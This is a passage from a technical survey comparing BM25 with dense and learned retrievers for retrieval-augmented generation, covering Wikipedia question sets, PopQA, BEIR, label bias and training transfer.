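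Passages that merely miss the answer harm larger models much less than passages that contain a wrong one. Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o the documents from their tests. With the right document, it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. With the foil, which repeats the name but lacks the answer, it was slightly less accurate than with no document, because it sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information. They then added a false sentence to the foil, such as one that names Electronic Arts as the game's publisher. This poisoned document lowered accuracy by 34% compared with no document. Five of the six dense retrievers ranked it above the right document in all 250 pairs.

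The definition of sufficient context does not exclude the poisoned document, which contains a plausible answer. Instructing the model to abstain may not help either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on matched sets of five passages. Degrading part of the context while leaving the answer in place lowered exact matches among answered questions only from 56.9% to 54.9%. The researchers also replaced the answer in a correct passage with a plausible wrong one, and instructing the models to abstain if the evidence was misleading did not work.

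*Scan or Index?* (2026) found that better retrieval also did not bring better answers on textbooks. The method with the highest evidence coverage had an answer accuracy of 0.864, compared with 0.892 for a method with less coverage. Another method, which scans the entire document, covered more of the evidence than dense retrieval, but its answer accuracy was only 0.011 higher, which is within the margin of error. Some evidence was also lost because not all the retrieved text fitted into the prompt. In 57 answers about books, the retrieved passages covered 92.0% of the evidence, and the text that fitted covered 90.4%.

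One remedy is to remove the distracting text. Wang and colleagues trained a model to keep only the useful sentences from the top passage that DPR returned. On Natural Questions, this raised the exact-match score by 4.3 points with FLAN-T5 as the reader and by 8.6 points with Llama 2.

Another approach is to make the reader decline more often. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B for this, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 20% of the training examples, all with insufficient context, but its abstentions on Musique fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A small separate model that leaves the reader unchanged worked better. It combines the automatic rater's sufficiency label with the reader's confidence estimate and blocks the answers most likely to be wrong. On HotpotQA, at the strictest settings, Gemma 27B's accuracy on the questions it still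 answered was more than ten points higher than with the confidence estimate alone. On Musique, where Gemma was seldom right, the label did not help.

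## Wikipedia questions about common and rare entities

Dense retrieval became popular largely because DPR beat BM25 on questions about Wikipedia. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on 58,880 Natural Questions pairs, and it beat BM25 on that dataset by 19 points in retrieval and nine in exact answers. BM25 did better only on SQuAD. Later work on the same 21 million passages found a smaller lead for DPR, and found that BM25 did better on questions about obscure people, places and works.

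### A stronger BM25 baseline

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, repeated the comparison with the released DPR models and their own search software. DPR's scores hardly changed, but BM25 scored higher than in the original paper on all five question sets, by nearly seven points on average. Ma and colleagues could not find the cause of the difference because Karpukhin and colleagues had not published their BM25 code. The table gives the percentage of questions with an answer in the first 20 passages, for a DPR model trained on every set except SQuAD.

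| Question set | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, replication | BM25 and DPR merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, DPR's retrieval lead fell from 12 points to 2.5, and BM25 moved ahead in answer accuracy. The reader answered 58.8% of questions exactly with BM25's passages and 57.5% with DPR's. On Natural Questions, DPR kept a lead of about five points in answer accuracy, but the reader did slightly worse once it received more than a certain number of DPR's passages. Adding more BM25 passages always improved its answers.

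The two retrievers mostly find different passages. On Natural Questions they share only about two of their top 20, which explains why merging the lists beat the better retriever on every set, though the gain on CuratedTREC was too small to rule out chance. Karpukhin and colleagues give two examples. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25 returned a passage on British cycling that repeats both country names, while DPR returned the article on the Irish Sea. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 returned a passage naming the actor, Paul Kaye, while DPR returned a biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor with no connection to the role.

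### EntityQuestions

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built a test from questions like the one about Thoros. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, kept those with a supporting sentence in Wikipedia, and turned them into questions with 24 templates, such as "Where was [E] born?", with up to 1,000 questions per template. Averaged over the templates, BM25 had an answer in its first 20 passages for 72.0% of questions and DPR for 49.7%. Counting every question equally gives 71.3% and 49.5%. Training DPR on four question sets instead of one raised its average only to 56.7%.

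| Question | DPR (%) | BM25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 85.0 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| Who was [E] created by? | 54.1 | 72.6 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 73.0 |

DPR led on only three of the 24 templates, by 2.7 points at most, and it did worst on questions about people. Many of its errors involved similar-looking names. For "Where was Arve Furset born?", about a Norwegian jazz musician, its first result was Gard Agdi, a figure from Norse legend. When asked who created the television series *Veep*, it returned Beep the Meep, an alien from the *Doctor Who* comics.

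This could be because DPR does not recognise the names, or because it has not learned what such questions ask for. Sciavolino and colleagues tested both explanations on question templates about birthplace, headquarters and creator.

When entities were sorted into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia links pointing to them, DPR did well on the most common ones and quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25's results depended much less on how common the entity was. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

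To test the effect of question type, they fine-tuned DPR on up to 8,000 facts per template. The names in the training facts shared no tokens with those in the test, so the network could not succeed by memorising names. The table shows the percentage of questions with an answer in the first 20 retrieved passages.

| Retriever | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
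| DPR, both encoders fine-tuned | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| DPR, only the passage encoder fine-tuned | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| DPR, only the question encoder fine-tuned | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

After fine-tuning on a question type, DPR could handle questions of that type about names it had never seen. Fine-tuning on a differently worded template ("What is the birthplace of [E]?") worked about as well, so DPR was not just learning a phrase. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the passage encoder. The vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions had been in a tight cluster, and fine-tuning spread them apart. A better question vector alone helps little when the passage vectors are so similar.

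This repair takes a lot of computation, because changing the passage encoder means recomputing all 21 million passage vectors. It also doesn't generalize to other questions. After fine-tuning on birthplaces, DPR's average over all 24 templates rose only from 49.7% to 56.2%, and its score on Natural Questions dropped from 80.1% to 62.8%. Mixing Natural Questions into the fine-tuning kept the Natural Questions score at 70.8%, but the template average fell to 47.4%, below its value before fine-tuning.

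Sciavolino and colleagues also kept one passage index and fine-tuned a separate question encoder for each template. With passage vectors from DPR's usual training, this reached 61.6% on average. With a passage encoder trained on PAQ, a large set of machine-generated questions that covers many more facts per article, it reached 68.4%, still below BM25's 72.0%. A system would also need to identify each question's template to pick the encoder.

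### Reading a dense vector as words

Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, looked for the missing names inside the vectors themselves. Before it became part of DPR, BERT learned to fill in masked words, and the component that did this still exists. It takes a vector *h* and gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a probability:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{v_i\cdot g(h)}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_j\cdot g(h)}}$$

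Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is BERT's stored vector for token *i*, and *g* is a small layer of the network. DPR's training never uses this component, yet it produces sensible words from DPR vectors. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the most likely words include "justices" and "nine", the answer. Over the Natural Questions development set, 63% of the words that a question shares with its correct passage were among the 20 most likely words for the question's vector, and 53% were among the 20 most likely for the passage's. Before DPR's training, the figures were 16% and 8%. A dense retriever thus still relies heavily on shared words, but its vectors capture only some of them.

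The words missing from DPR's passage vectors are often names. A passage titled "Michael Jack" answers the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", but "michael" ranks low among the words decoded from the passage's vector, and DPR does not retrieve the passage. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. For questions where BM25 found a right passage in its first five results, they checked the rank of the lowest-ranked word shared by the question and the passage. That word typically ranked much lower when DPR missed the passage than when DPR found it.

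That is only a correlation, so they put the words back and measured the effect. For each token *t* they computed a vector *s<sub>t</sub>* from which the word-filling component would predict *t*. They then added the vectors of a text's tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* to the text's original vector *e*, weighting rare tokens more, as BM25 does:

$$e'=e+\lambda\,\frac{\ell}{\lVert\ell\rVert},\qquad \ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{idf}(x_i)\,s_{x_i}$$

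The number λ sets the strength of the correction. When a question and a passage share a rare token, both vectors contain the same large component, which raises their dot product. The method needs no retraining. It raised DPR's score at 20 passages from 49.7% to 65.4% on EntityQuestions and from 48.9% to 59.7% on SQuAD. On the Natural Questions development set, where names matter less, the change was small (78.1% to 79.4%).

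About half of DPR's improvement came from giving rare words more weight. On the EntityQuestions development set, DPR scored 50.4% without the added words, 57.7% with all words weighted equally, and 65.2% with rare words weighted more. Part of the remaining gap to BM25 arises because BERT splits uncommon words into pieces ("Reba" becomes "re" and "ba"), while BM25 normally matches whole words. When BM25 had to match those pieces instead, its score on EntityQuestions fell from 71.4% to 66.2%, within a point of the corrected DPR.

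### A dense retriever trained to imitate BM25

If a dense model could be trained to rank passages by rare names, DPR's loss of those names would be a fault of its training, not of dense vectors. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* by training a dense model to imitate BM25. They used 37 million sentences sampled from Wikipedia as queries. For each query, they took BM25's top ten results as positive passages and five passages from the bottom of its list as negatives. They used the same loss function as DPR.

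The imitator matched BM25 much more closely when trained on more text, which exposes a network to more rare words. Chen and colleagues measured how highly it ranked BM25's own first choice, on a scale where 100% means always at the top. It scored 76.5% when trained on the 59,000 Natural Questions and 92.4% when trained on the Wikipedia sentences.

The imitator behaves like BM25 in other ways too. Shuffling the words of each question lowered DPR's score on Natural Questions by eight points and the imitator's by 0.1. On EntityQuestions, the imitator alone scored 68.4% at 20 passages, close to BM25's 70.8% and well above the 56.6% of a DPR model trained on several question sets.

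To keep DPR's strengths, they joined the two models' vectors end to end. The dot product of the joined vectors is the sum of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{DPR}}(q,p)+\mu\,\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{imitator}}(q,p)$$

The weight μ balances the two. This combined retriever, SPAR, scored 73.6% on EntityQuestions, slightly more than DPR merged with BM25 itself (73.3%). On SQuAD it scored 73.0%, against 71.1% for BM25 and 52.0% for DPR. SPAR's longer vector did not explain its gain on Natural Questions, since joining two separately trained DPR models helped much less.

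Dense vectors can therefore store rare names well enough to tell 21 million Wikipedia passages apart, but ordinary question-and-passage training doesn't produce vectors that do this. Even starting DPR's training from the imitator's weights brought almost no benefit, scoring 78.1% on Natural Questions against 78.3% for ordinary DPR. Chen and colleagues had to keep the imitator as a separate model, which took three days to train on 64 graphics processors. Joining the vectors also doubles the size of the index, so a system that can run BM25 beside a dense retriever gets nearly the same result with fewer resources.

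### From passages to answers: PopQA

The experiments on EntityQuestions measure only retrieval. A language model may be able to answer a question without retrieval, and this is more likely for famous entities, which dense retrievers also handle best. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced the PopQA dataset to study this. It contains about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts with 16 templates, and it measures an entity's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. A model's answer counts as correct if it contains any accepted answer.

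Without retrieved passages, OpenAI's GPT-3 (davinci-003), the largest model in the study, answered about 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, it answered 19% correctly, only slightly more than the 16% of the much smaller GPT-Neo 20B. Retrieval helped most on these questions, where GPT-Neo 2.7B with one paragraph from the dense retriever Contriever outperformed GPT-3 without retrieval.

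Which retriever works better also depends on how popular the entity is. Over all of PopQA, models answered more accurately with Contriever's paragraph than with BM25's. This version of Contriever had further training on MS MARCO, so its advantage did not come from training on Wikipedia questions. For the least popular entities, BM25's paragraph was better, as it was on EntityQuestions. For popular entities, GPT-3 did as well or better with no paragraph.

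The researchers explained that last result by sorting the questions according to whether GPT-3 was right with Contriever's paragraph and without it.

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

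These figures also give GPT-3's accuracy according to whether the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, which it did for 42% of questions. On those, GPT-3 was right about 51% of the time unaided and 84% with the paragraph. On the other 58%, it was right about 22% of the time unaided and 10% with the paragraph. With the paragraph, it missed about two thirds of these questions that it had answered correctly unaided, and the few it got right only with the paragraph offset about a quarter of that loss. If the 84% and 10% held for other retrievers, one whose first paragraph contained the answer for fewer than about a third of all the questions would lower GPT-3's overall accuracy.

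In typical failures, the retriever returned an article about a different entity with the same name. GPT-3 correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter without retrieval, but answered incorrectly when Contriever supplied an article about a mathematician with the same name. BM25 would not reliably prevent this error, because its advantage on rare entities comes from matching the name, which both articles contain.

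*When Not to Trust Language Models* therefore proposes retrieving only for entities below a popularity threshold, set separately for each template. GPT-3 reached 46.5% with this rule, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. The best version used Contriever's paragraphs for rare entities and text written by GPT-3 itself for popular ones. The rule works only for entities with a page-view count, which a company's product or a legal case may not have. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, uses the reader's confidence instead. The system merges BM25 and dense results, starts with five passages and fetches more while confidence is low. On one set of factual questions, 57.6% of its high-confidence answers matched the reference exactly and none of its low-confidence ones did, so low confidence is a good reason to abstain.

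### BM25 and dense retrieval on Wikipedia in 2026

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 25,870 questions, of which 14,267 came from PopQA and the rest from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model first answered from memory, then received five Wikipedia passages and a chance to revise. Another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. All figures are percentages of the whole question set.

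| Source of passages | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.38 |
| DPR | 9.32 | 3.05 | 53.65 |
| BM25 | 10.58 | 3.33 | 54.63 |
| BM25, then a reranker | 13.42 | 3.06 | 57.75 |

BM25 led DPR by one point, and a reranker added three more. These averages pool the three question sets, so they may hide a DPR lead on Natural Questions and a larger BM25 lead on PopQA. The share of correct answers that became wrong after retrieval was almost the same for each retriever. But when none of the passages contained the answer, the model got 16.5% of its previously correct answers wrong with DPR and 21.1% with the reranker, perhaps because the reranker's passages look more convincing even when they lack the answer. A passage that confirms the answer can also mislead the model. Llama correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second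 wife, but switched to Anne of Cleves after receiving a passage that confirmed its answer and also mentioned Anne of Cleves.

Dense retrieval did better in other 2026 comparisons on Wikipedia text, including Pandey's tests on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and the 2WikiMultiHopQA results in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization*.

These studies differ in their questions but not in how clean their text is, so text quality can't account for the disagreement. Natural Questions consists of real searches, mostly about well-known subjects. Two-step HotpotQA questions often leave out the name of the page that holds the answer. Questions in PopQA and EntityQuestions always include that name, which is often rare.

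Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used DPR, a 2020 model with narrow training, so its one-point deficit does not show how a newer model would do. Ram and colleagues' results give some idea of the effect of broader training. S-MPNet, a dense model trained on many datasets, scored 57.6% on EntityQuestions, against 49.7% for DPR and 71.4% for BM25. Adding the lost words back raised S-MPNet's score to 68.5%, so even the better-trained model had been losing names.

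## BEIR: retrievers trained on web search data tested in other domains

BEIR, which Thakur and colleagues published in 2021, changes both the questions and the documents, whereas the Wikipedia experiments changed only the questions. The benchmark has 18 English datasets covering nine search tasks: answering questions, checking facts, predicting citations, finding duplicate questions, and searching for arguments, news, tweets, biomedical papers and encyclopedia entries. The collections range from 3,633 documents on nutrition to 14.9 million on biomedicine.

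BEIR tests retrievers zero-shot, without further training on examples from the collection they must search. Most organisations that want to search their own documents are in this position, and 11 of the 18 datasets have no training questions.

BEIR measures how well retrievers rank documents, using nDCG@10. No language model reads the results, so BEIR can't show how often a RAG system would answer wrongly or abstain. Some of its tasks, such as finding papers that a given paper would cite, don't call for a written answer.

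### The 2021 results

Thakur and colleagues compared BM25 with nine neural systems, eight of them trained on MS MARCO. Those eight beat BM25 on MS MARCO by 7 to 18 points out of 100, but most of them lost their lead on the other 18 datasets.

| System | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | Average on the other 18 datasets, relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | – |
| DPR (dense) | 0.177 | −47.7% |
| DeepCT (word index, learned weights) | 0.296 | −27.9% |
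| SPARTA (word index, learned weights) | 0.351 | −20.3% |
| ANCE (dense) | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B (dense) | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| docT5query (BM25 on expanded documents) | 0.338 | +1.6% |
| ColBERT (one vector per token) | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| BM25 with a reranker | 0.413 | +11% |

The last column gives differences relative to BM25. BM25 averages 0.423 on the 18 datasets, so in absolute terms TAS-B trails it by about 0.01 and DPR by nearly 0.20. DPR is the only neural system here not trained on MS MARCO. It was trained on four question-answering datasets, mostly about Wikipedia.

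DeepCT and SPARTA also did badly, although both search an index of words. They use a neural network to weight each word, and the weighting learned from Bing queries did not work well in other domains. Poor transfer is therefore not limited to dense vectors. docT5query learned from the same queries but uses BM25 for scoring. For each document, it generates 40 questions the document might answer and appends them to the text, which gives BM25 more words to match.

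The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | What the system must find | BM25 | DPR | ANCE | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 + reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | papers that answer a biomedical question | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.306 | 0.383 | 0.474 | 0.523 |
| Touché-2020 | arguments on a disputed question | 0.367 | 0.131 | 0.240 | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| FiQA-2018 | answers to a finance question | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.347 |
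| ArguAna | the counterargument to an argument | 0.315 | 0.175 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.233 | 0.311 |

BioASQ is the clearest case of unfamiliar subject matter. Its 500 questions average eight words, and for each one the system has to find about five relevant papers among 14.9 million. BM25 computes its word weights from those papers, while a network trained on Bing queries has probably seen few of the gene and drug names in them. All three single-vector retrievers score below BM25, TAS-B by 8 points and ANCE by 16, but ColBERT, which compares individual tokens, scores slightly higher than BM25.

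Touché-2020 uses ordinary words, but its task is unfamiliar because a relevant document is a good argument, which may not answer a question the way an MS MARCO passage does. Even the reranker scores almost ten points below BM25. TAS-B also tends to retrieve short texts, which lowers its score further. Its results have a median length of 14 words, while the arguments in the collection average 292. The dataset has only 49 questions, so its scores are less certain than those of the other datasets.

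Dense retrieval does well on FiQA, whose questions share comparatively few words with the posts that answer them. TAS-B beats BM25 by six points, and every other neural system in the table except DPR also beats BM25. The neural systems rank in a different order than usual on ArguAna, where each query is an entire argument. ANCE and TAS-B, which encode the argument as a single vector, beat BM25, ColBERT and the reranker. DPR, which also uses a single vector, comes last.

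Tests on web search alone would not have predicted this. *Are We There Yet?* (Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) tested dense retrievers for hidden weaknesses in web search, including on questions with rare words and questions unlike those in training. The dense retrievers passed nearly every check, and the main reason to reject them was the computation needed to produce the vectors. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) found that a dense retriever's score on its training domain does not reliably predict its score on a new collection, or even how it will rank there against other dense retrievers.

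### Relevance labels that favour word matching

The main objection to BEIR's results is that the labels may favor retrievers that match words. Nobody can read 14.9 million documents for each question, so the makers of a dataset run a few search systems, and annotators judge only what those systems return. The scoring treats every other document as irrelevant. If those systems matched words, annotators may never see a relevant document that uses different words, and a dense retriever gets no credit for finding it.

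Suppose two documents answer a question, but annotators saw only one of them. BM25 ranks the labelled document first and misses the other, so its nDCG is 1.0. A dense retriever ranks the unlabelled document first and the labelled one second, so it scores 0.63. Once an annotator labels the missing document as well, a perfect ranking contains both. The dense retriever's score then rises to 1.0, and BM25's drops to 1 / 1.63 = 0.61.

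Several BEIR datasets carry this risk. BioASQ's candidates for annotation were found by term matching, and seven of the eight techniques used to build the tweet dataset Signal-1M relied on it.

Thakur and colleagues tested the objection on TREC-COVID, which has 50 questions about COVID-19 research. The objection should have applied less to this dataset than to most, because many teams' search systems contributed documents for annotation. The researchers counted how many of each retriever's top ten results had not been judged. They then judged these 980 question-document pairs themselves, without knowing which system had returned which document.

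| System | Unjudged results in the first ten (%) | nDCG@10 with original labels | nDCG@10 with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4 | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| DPR | 30.6 | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| ANCE | 14.4 | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | 31.8 | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| ColBERT | 12.4 | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| BM25 + reranker | 1.6 | 0.757 | 0.760 |

With the added labels, ANCE went from a tie with BM25 to a lead of nearly seven points. The objection is therefore right about the direction of the error, which can be large enough to decide a close comparison. But missing labels don't explain the whole deficit, because TAS-B still trails BM25 by 11 points after the labels are added, and DPR trails it by 22. Nobody added labels for all 18 datasets, so the average bias is unknown. An average gap as small as TAS-B's 2.8% could easily disappear with complete labels.

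Other work suggests that missing labels are common. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) built *DuReader_retrieval*, a Chinese dataset of questions from the search engine Baidu, and had people check the top results from BM25 and four neural retrievers. This raised the average number of passages labeled relevant per question from 2.43 to 4.91, and 71.5% of the questions had at least one relevant passage that was previously unlabeled.

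In *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022) measured what share of a question's words occur in its labelled document. On six BEIR datasets, BM25 tended to lead where this share was high and dense retrievers where it was low, except on Quora, where the task is to find another question with the same meaning. Ren and colleagues take a high share as a sign of biased labels. That is one possible cause, but researchers and doctors also search in the terms used in their literature. In that case the overlap is a real feature of the task, and BM25's advantage from it is legitimate.

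The problem persists. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) used BM25 to help build its reference labels and then reported BM25 among the most consistent retrievers.

### What decides whether training transfers

BEIR compares systems that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the training data. Ren and colleagues isolated that effect by training one architecture, RocketQAv2, on different questions and documents and testing each version on the same six BEIR datasets. They measured MRR@10, which scores each question as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or 0 if none of the first ten results is relevant. The table gives averages on a 100-point scale.

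| Training questions | Number of questions | Average MRR@10 on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5,000 | 19.4 |
| Natural Questions | 50,000 | 29.2 |
| MS MARCO | 50,000 | 37.2 |
| MS MARCO | 500,000 | 39.6 |
| None (BM25) | – | 42.2 |

More training questions helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 MS MARCO questions added 2.4 points. Replacing 50,000 questions from Natural Questions with 50,000 from MS MARCO added 8 points, so the source of the questions mattered more than their number.

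One difference between sources is vocabulary. To compare two sets of questions, Ren and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words of each, apart from very common words such as "the", and computed a weighted Jaccard similarity:

$$J(S,T)=\frac{\sum_{w}\min(S_w,T_w)}{\sum_{w}\max(S_w,T_w)}$$

Here *S<sub>w</sub>* and *T<sub>w</sub>* are the frequencies of word *w* in the training and test questions. The result is 1 if both sets use the same words equally often and 0 if they have no word in common. On most test datasets, retrievers scored higher when the vocabulary of their training questions was closer to that of the test questions, and the same held for documents.

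The other difference is the type of question. In Natural Questions, 40% of the questions are "who" questions. MS MARCO has the most even mixture of the training sets, with many "what" and "how" questions and about a quarter that are not phrased as questions. SearchQA consists of quiz clues, 99% of which are statements. Compared with a model trained on Natural Questions, the SearchQA model did better on ArguAna (15.8 against 9.7) and SciFact (44.1 against 40.5), whose queries are nearly all statements. It did worse on the other four datasets, including SciDocs, whose queries are also statements, so the match in type doesn't fully explain the results.

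This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a few training sets and six test sets, and because vocabulary, question type and difficulty change together from one training set to the next. Training on HotpotQA questions gave the worst transfer, an average of 23.3, perhaps because its two-step questions are unlike ordinary ones.

The average fell slightly, from 39.1 to 38.1, when the collection that supplied the wrong passages for training (the negatives) grew from 1.4 million to 138 million passages. Ren and colleagues suspect that the retriever learns more of its training domain's peculiarities when the negatives come from a larger part of that domain.

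### Training on the target collection

If the training data is the cause, training on questions from the target collection should recover most of the lost performance. To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained a dense retriever on 86,000 Baidu searches, using much the same method as DPR, with negatives from BM25. They tested it on cMedQA, which has questions from online medical consultations, and on cCOVID-News, which pairs questions with news articles about the pandemic. Then they trained it further on data from each domain and tested it again.

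| Test set | Measure | BM25 | Dense, trained on Baidu searches | Dense, trained further on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu searches | MRR@10 | 21.0 | 54.0 | – |
| | Recall@50 | 70.0 | 91.3 | – |
| cMedQA | MRR@10 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| | Recall@50 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 40.4 |
| cCOVID-News | MRR@10 | 57.5 | 14.0 | 56.7 |
| | Recall@50 | 85.7 | 38.0 | 87.8 |

Further training restored the dense retriever's large lead over BM25 on the medical questions. On the news articles, it raised the dense retriever's score from a quarter of BM25's to a tie, although Qiu and colleagues describe the result as a large advantage on the target domain. BM25 scored nine times as high on the news articles as on the medical questions, which suggests that the news questions reuse the articles' wording and leave a dense retriever little to add.

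### Generated questions as training data

Qiu and colleagues had labelled questions from each target domain, which most organisations lack. From about 2020, researchers tried to replace them with questions written by a model. The version in BEIR, called GenQ, works in three steps:

1. Thakur and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text-generating model, on MS MARCO pairs in reverse, so that it takes a passage and writes a question that the passage answers.
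2. T5 wrote five questions for each document in the target collection, up to a limit of 100,000 documents.
3. They continued training TAS-B on these pairs, using the other documents in each batch as wrong answers, and so produced a separate retriever for each collection.

GenQ improved TAS-B on specialised material, raising its score from 0.481 to 0.619 on TREC-COVID and from 0.314 to 0.347 on questions from the Stack Exchange forums. On Wikipedia, it lowered the score on Natural Questions from 0.463 to 0.358. Its average over the 18 datasets was 3.6% below BM25, slightly worse than TAS-B without the extra training.

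One weakness is that training treats every pair as equally good. A generated question may be vague or fit several documents, and a "wrong" document in the batch may well answer it. GPL (generative pseudo labelling), published in 2021, adds a reranker to grade the pairs. For each generated question *q*, the method takes the source passage *p*⁺ and a similar passage *p*⁻ that an existing retriever returned. The reranker scores both, and the dense retriever learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores:

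$$L=\Big(\big[\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)-\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-)\big]-\big[\mathrm{CE}(q,p^+)-\mathrm{CE}(q,p^-)\big]\Big)^2$$

CE is the reranker's score. If it gives the source passage 9 and the other passage 2, the retriever has to learn a gap of 7. If the second passage also answers the question and gets 8, the target gap is only 1, so training no longer pushes a good passage far away.

Promptagator, which Google researchers published in 2022, accounted for differences between tasks in what counts as relevant. It gave a large language model up to eight example pairs of queries and passages from the target task and had it write queries of the same kind, such as claims to check or arguments to oppose. A generator trained on MS MARCO, by contrast, writes web-style questions for every task. Promptagator then discarded any query for which a first version of the retriever did not return the passage the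 query was written from.

Ren and colleagues compared several methods on three datasets. QGen is an earlier method that trains on generated questions without a reranker. LaPraDoR multiplies a dense retriever's score by BM25's.

| Method | BioASQ | SciFact | FiQA-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
| QGen | 39.8 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| GPL | 42.5 | 65.2 | 33.1 |
| LaPraDoR without BM25 | 30.8 | 59.9 | 31.4 |
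| LaPraDoR with BM25 | 51.1 | 68.7 | 34.3 |

Scores are nDCG@10 on a 100-point scale. GPL beat QGen on every collection but still trailed BM25 on the two scientific ones, BioASQ and SciFact. The original GPL experiments had shrunk the BioASQ collection by removing irrelevant documents at random, so Ren and colleagues reran the method on the full collection. Multiplying the dense retriever's score by the BM25 score helped far more on the scientific collections, adding 20 points on BioASQ and nine on SciFact.

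### Current embedding models

People now rarely adapt a retriever to each collection, because developers of general embedding models train them in advance on data from many domains and tasks. They train in several stages, in some cases with generated data, and release one model for everyone.

In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev (2026) tested 33 off-the-shelf retrievers without tuning them for any dataset. The BEIR column gives average nDCG@10 over the 14 publicly available datasets. LoTTE is a set of forum questions on unusual topics, and its column gives the share with a relevant result in the top five.

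| Retriever | BEIR | LoTTE |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.251 | 0.279 |
| BM25 | 0.427 | 0.477 |
| TAS-B | 0.427 | 0.572 |
| SPLADE-v3 (learned sparse) | 0.508 | 0.701 |
| BGE large v1.5 | 0.528 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.529 | 0.689 |
| EmbeddingGemma, 0.3 billion parameters | 0.560 | 0.774 |
| GTE large v1.5 | 0.587 | 0.794 |
| NV-Embed-v2, built on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.612 | 0.876 |

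On BEIR, 19 of the 25 dense retrievers beat BM25, including every general-purpose embedding model tested. NV-Embed-v2 beats it by 43% and GTE by 37%. TAS-B ties with BM25, and the five that score lower all come from the early years of dense retrieval. The old finding that BM25 is hard to beat without training on the target collection no longer holds for BEIR as a whole.

This average leaves out four datasets, including BioASQ, where the 2021 dense retrievers did badly, but their absence changes little. Over the same 14 datasets, the 2021 scores average 0.430 for BM25 and 0.428 for TAS-B, which agrees with Velev's tie. The average also doesn't show whether the new models win on every dataset. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) collects published scores for five of them, and the embedding model BGE-M3 beats BM25 on all five, including SciFact (0.725 against 0.665) and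 HotpotQA (0.714 against 0.603), where TAS-B and ANCE had both lost to BM25.

The better models take longer to run, though not always much longer. On BEIR, NV-Embed-v2 took 159 milliseconds per question on four high-end graphics processors and GTE took 37. BM25 averaged 28 over all of Velev's datasets. Some models' scores also depend on the wording of the instruction that precedes each question. KaLM-Embedding scored nine points below its published BEIR result when Velev gave it one general instruction instead of a separate one for each dataset.

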